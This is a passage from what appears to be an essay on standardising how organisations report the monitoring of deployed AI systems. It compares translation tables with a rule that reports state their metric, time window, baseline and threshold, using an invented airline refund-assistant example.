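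Such a table would prevent many misunderstandings, but readers could not use it to convert one count into another. Suppose that out of 100 events, 60 meet only the OECD's definition, 10 meet only the agencies' definition and 30 meet both. The OECD's count is 90 and the agencies' is 40. Someone who knows only the OECD's count and that the definitions overlap cannot work out the agencies' count. Somebody would also have to update the table whenever one of the texts changed.

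**A rule that every organisation state its metric, time window, baseline and threshold.** The organisation could still choose all four. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants wanted something close to this, with agreed baselines and then "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. Consider a typical vague sentence, invented for this purpose, from an airline's report on its refund assistant:

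> The assistant performed reliably throughout the quarter, with no significant drift.

"Reliably" could refer to outages, complaints or correct decisions, and "drift" could mean a change in passengers' requests or in the assistant's accuracy. Under the rule, the airline would have to write something like this:

> From 29 June to 27 September 2026, staff rechecked a random sample of 400 refund decisions each week. They agreed with 4,919 of the 5,200 (94.6%). The baseline was 95% agreement on 1,600 decisions from the first four weeks after release. The airline investigates any week below 92%. Agreement fell to 91% in one week, which staff traced to new fare rules.

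The first version was true in a sense, because the quarter's average is so close to the baseline that chance could easily explain the difference. But it did not show that in one week almost one decision in ten was wrong. The time window matters because an airline that compared only the quarterly average with its threshold would never have investigated. The new version also includes the sample size and the source of the correct answers, which the four-part rule leaves out. Readers could not judge the percentages without them, so the rule should probably require them too.

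This rule avoids several of the obstacles. It works for a hospital or a coding agent, does not tie anyone to a metric that may soon be out of date, and requires companies to publish totals but not conversations. However, a company could fill in all the blanks with an easy metric and a threshold it will never cross, though readers would at least be able to see this.

| | Core vocabulary and sector metrics | Translation tables | Stating the metric, window, baseline and threshold |
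|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders compare companies? | Yes, within a sector | Only their definitions | Only if they choose the same metric |
| Does it suit different uses? | Yes, except where sectors overlap | Yes | Yes |
| How often does it need revision? | Often, for the metrics | Whenever a source text changes | Rarely |
| Risk of gaming | High, because everyone has the same target | None of its own | Companies may choose easy targets |
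| Who has to agree? | Each sector | Only the people who write the table | A regulator, or large customers |

A sector could also use the third proposal to prepare for the first. If every lender had to publish its metric and threshold, a committee choosing one metric for all lenders could first see which were already common and which had missed failures discovered later.
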